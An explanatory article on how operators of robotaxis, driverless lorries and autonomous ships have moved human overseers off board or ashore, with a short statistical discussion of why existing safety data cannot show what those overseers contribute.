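Robotaxi companies have taken people out of vehicles in stages. When Waymo first ran cars with nobody at the wheel in Arizona in 2017, an employee sat in the back. In September 2025 Tesla moved the monitors in its Austin cars from the passenger seat to the driver's seat for motorway trips, so that they could steer and brake. Tesla apparently wanted them to be able to do more than stop the car, because stopping in a lane at high speed can itself be dangerous.

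In January 2026 Tesla began giving some passengers rides with no employee in the car, while other cars in the same fleet kept their safety monitors. People filmed other Teslas following some of the cars without monitors. Within days, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said some rides had also taken place without a follow car.

An overseer in a follow car is near the robotaxi but not on board. They can see it from outside, along with people close behind it whom its passengers might miss, and can reach it on foot if it breaks down. But they can't feel it brake, and they can't stop it without a radio link. They face ordinary traffic, but the robotaxi's mistakes mostly endanger other people. A follow car also costs more than a monitor because it requires a second vehicle, so it makes little sense except as a short step before removing people altogether.

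It is hard to tell what evidence persuaded Tesla. Musk had publicly promised to remove the monitors by the end of 2025, and that deadline may have mattered as much as test results. State law also explains some of the differences between places. Tesla kept drivers at the wheel in California, where it lacked the permits that the state requires for driverless cars, but Texas required no such permits when the service opened in Austin.

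Aurora began driverless lorry deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after completing what it called its safety case, a structured argument that the lorries were safe enough. An observer rode in the back of the cab on some early trips. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the lorries, asked Aurora to put someone back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but said this was unnecessary for safety. Its software would still do all the driving, including pulling over if something failed.

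Aurora's observer therefore shared the danger without having a duty to supervise, the reverse of a remote driver's position. This shows why the number of people on board is a poor measure of oversight. PACCAR was concerned about the lorry rather than the software, and presumably about its own reputation and legal liability. The change was not a response to a crash or a poor record. Aurora turned to lorries from a different manufacturer, International, to run with empty cabs again.

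Regulations can also require a person on board for jobs other than driving. When a lorry breaks down on an American highway, the driver has to put warning triangles on the road behind it. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead, and the federal regulator granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

### Has anyone compared the same route with and without people?

No operator appears to have published performance data for the same routes with and without people on board, though several have published figures that look relevant.

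| Operator | Published | Why it doesn't answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Yara | 175 voyages in about two years | The ship still had a crew to supervise it |
| US Navy | 46,651 nautical miles by four vessels | Combines miles with and without people |
| Aurora | Driverless miles | Includes miles with an observer in the cab |
| Waymo | Driverless miles and crashes | No matching mileage with a safety driver |

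Some of the missing figures must exist, because a company knows when it has an employee in a vehicle. Waymo or Aurora could publish them without revealing how its software works. But simply comparing trips with and without people on board would be misleading, because operators tend to keep people on board for new software, unfamiliar routes and bad weather.

Accidents on a single ship are also too rare to be much use in judging its safety. The Yara Birkeland sails about two and a half times a week, or 130 times a year. If it had a serious accident once in 1,000 voyages, we would expect one every seven or eight years. Even if its first 175 voyages had all passed without a serious accident, we could only be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 58, and no shipowner would accept a rate close to that.

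A better approach would be to count smaller events, such as late responses to alarms, close passes and corrections to the ship's course. Once the ship had approval to sail empty, its owner could draw lots each week to decide whether the crew sailed or watched from shore. With the same ship, route and software, any difference would come from where the crew were. The comparison would still combine the effect of danger with those of delay and a poorer view, but the owner would learn how much difference it made to have the crew on board. The IMO could ask for these records as it gathers experience with its voluntary code, which it plans to do before writing the binding one. It was due to start organising this in December 2026.

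### When someone on board and someone ashore check each other

For now, many operators use overseers on board and at a distance at the same time. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes survey ships with small crews whose specialists increasingly work from shore. Haagensen is an executive at Ocean Infinity, which sells such services, so his account is favourable, but the arrangement is an obvious compromise. People on board can look, listen and make repairs, while those ashore can watch instruments without the discomforts of being at sea.

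On the first shift with three ships, Kenneth Vestly, Massterly's technician ashore, worked with the crews on all three bridges. He told Workboat365 that good tools helped but that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". Frikk Sandvik, the project's coordinator, had expected the difficulties to be technical, but he found that more of the work was changing procedures and getting the teams at sea and ashore to trust each other.

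Even if the bridge crew and the engineer ashore trust each other, neither should assume that the other has checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. But if half of each one's misses happen because a sensor has failed and neither screen shows the fault, a little over 5% get past both. The second person then prevents only about half of the misses instead of nine-tenths.

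Two overseers therefore help most when they have different sources of information. A bridge crew can smell hot oil that no sensor has detected, and an engineer ashore may notice that one ship's motor runs warmer than the other two. Massterly's control room reproduces the ships' alarms and camera views, which makes conversation easier but also lets one faulty sensor mislead everyone. The crew on the Therese told Workboat365 that they were looking forward to joining their colleague on shore, but once they do, all of them will depend on the same sensors.
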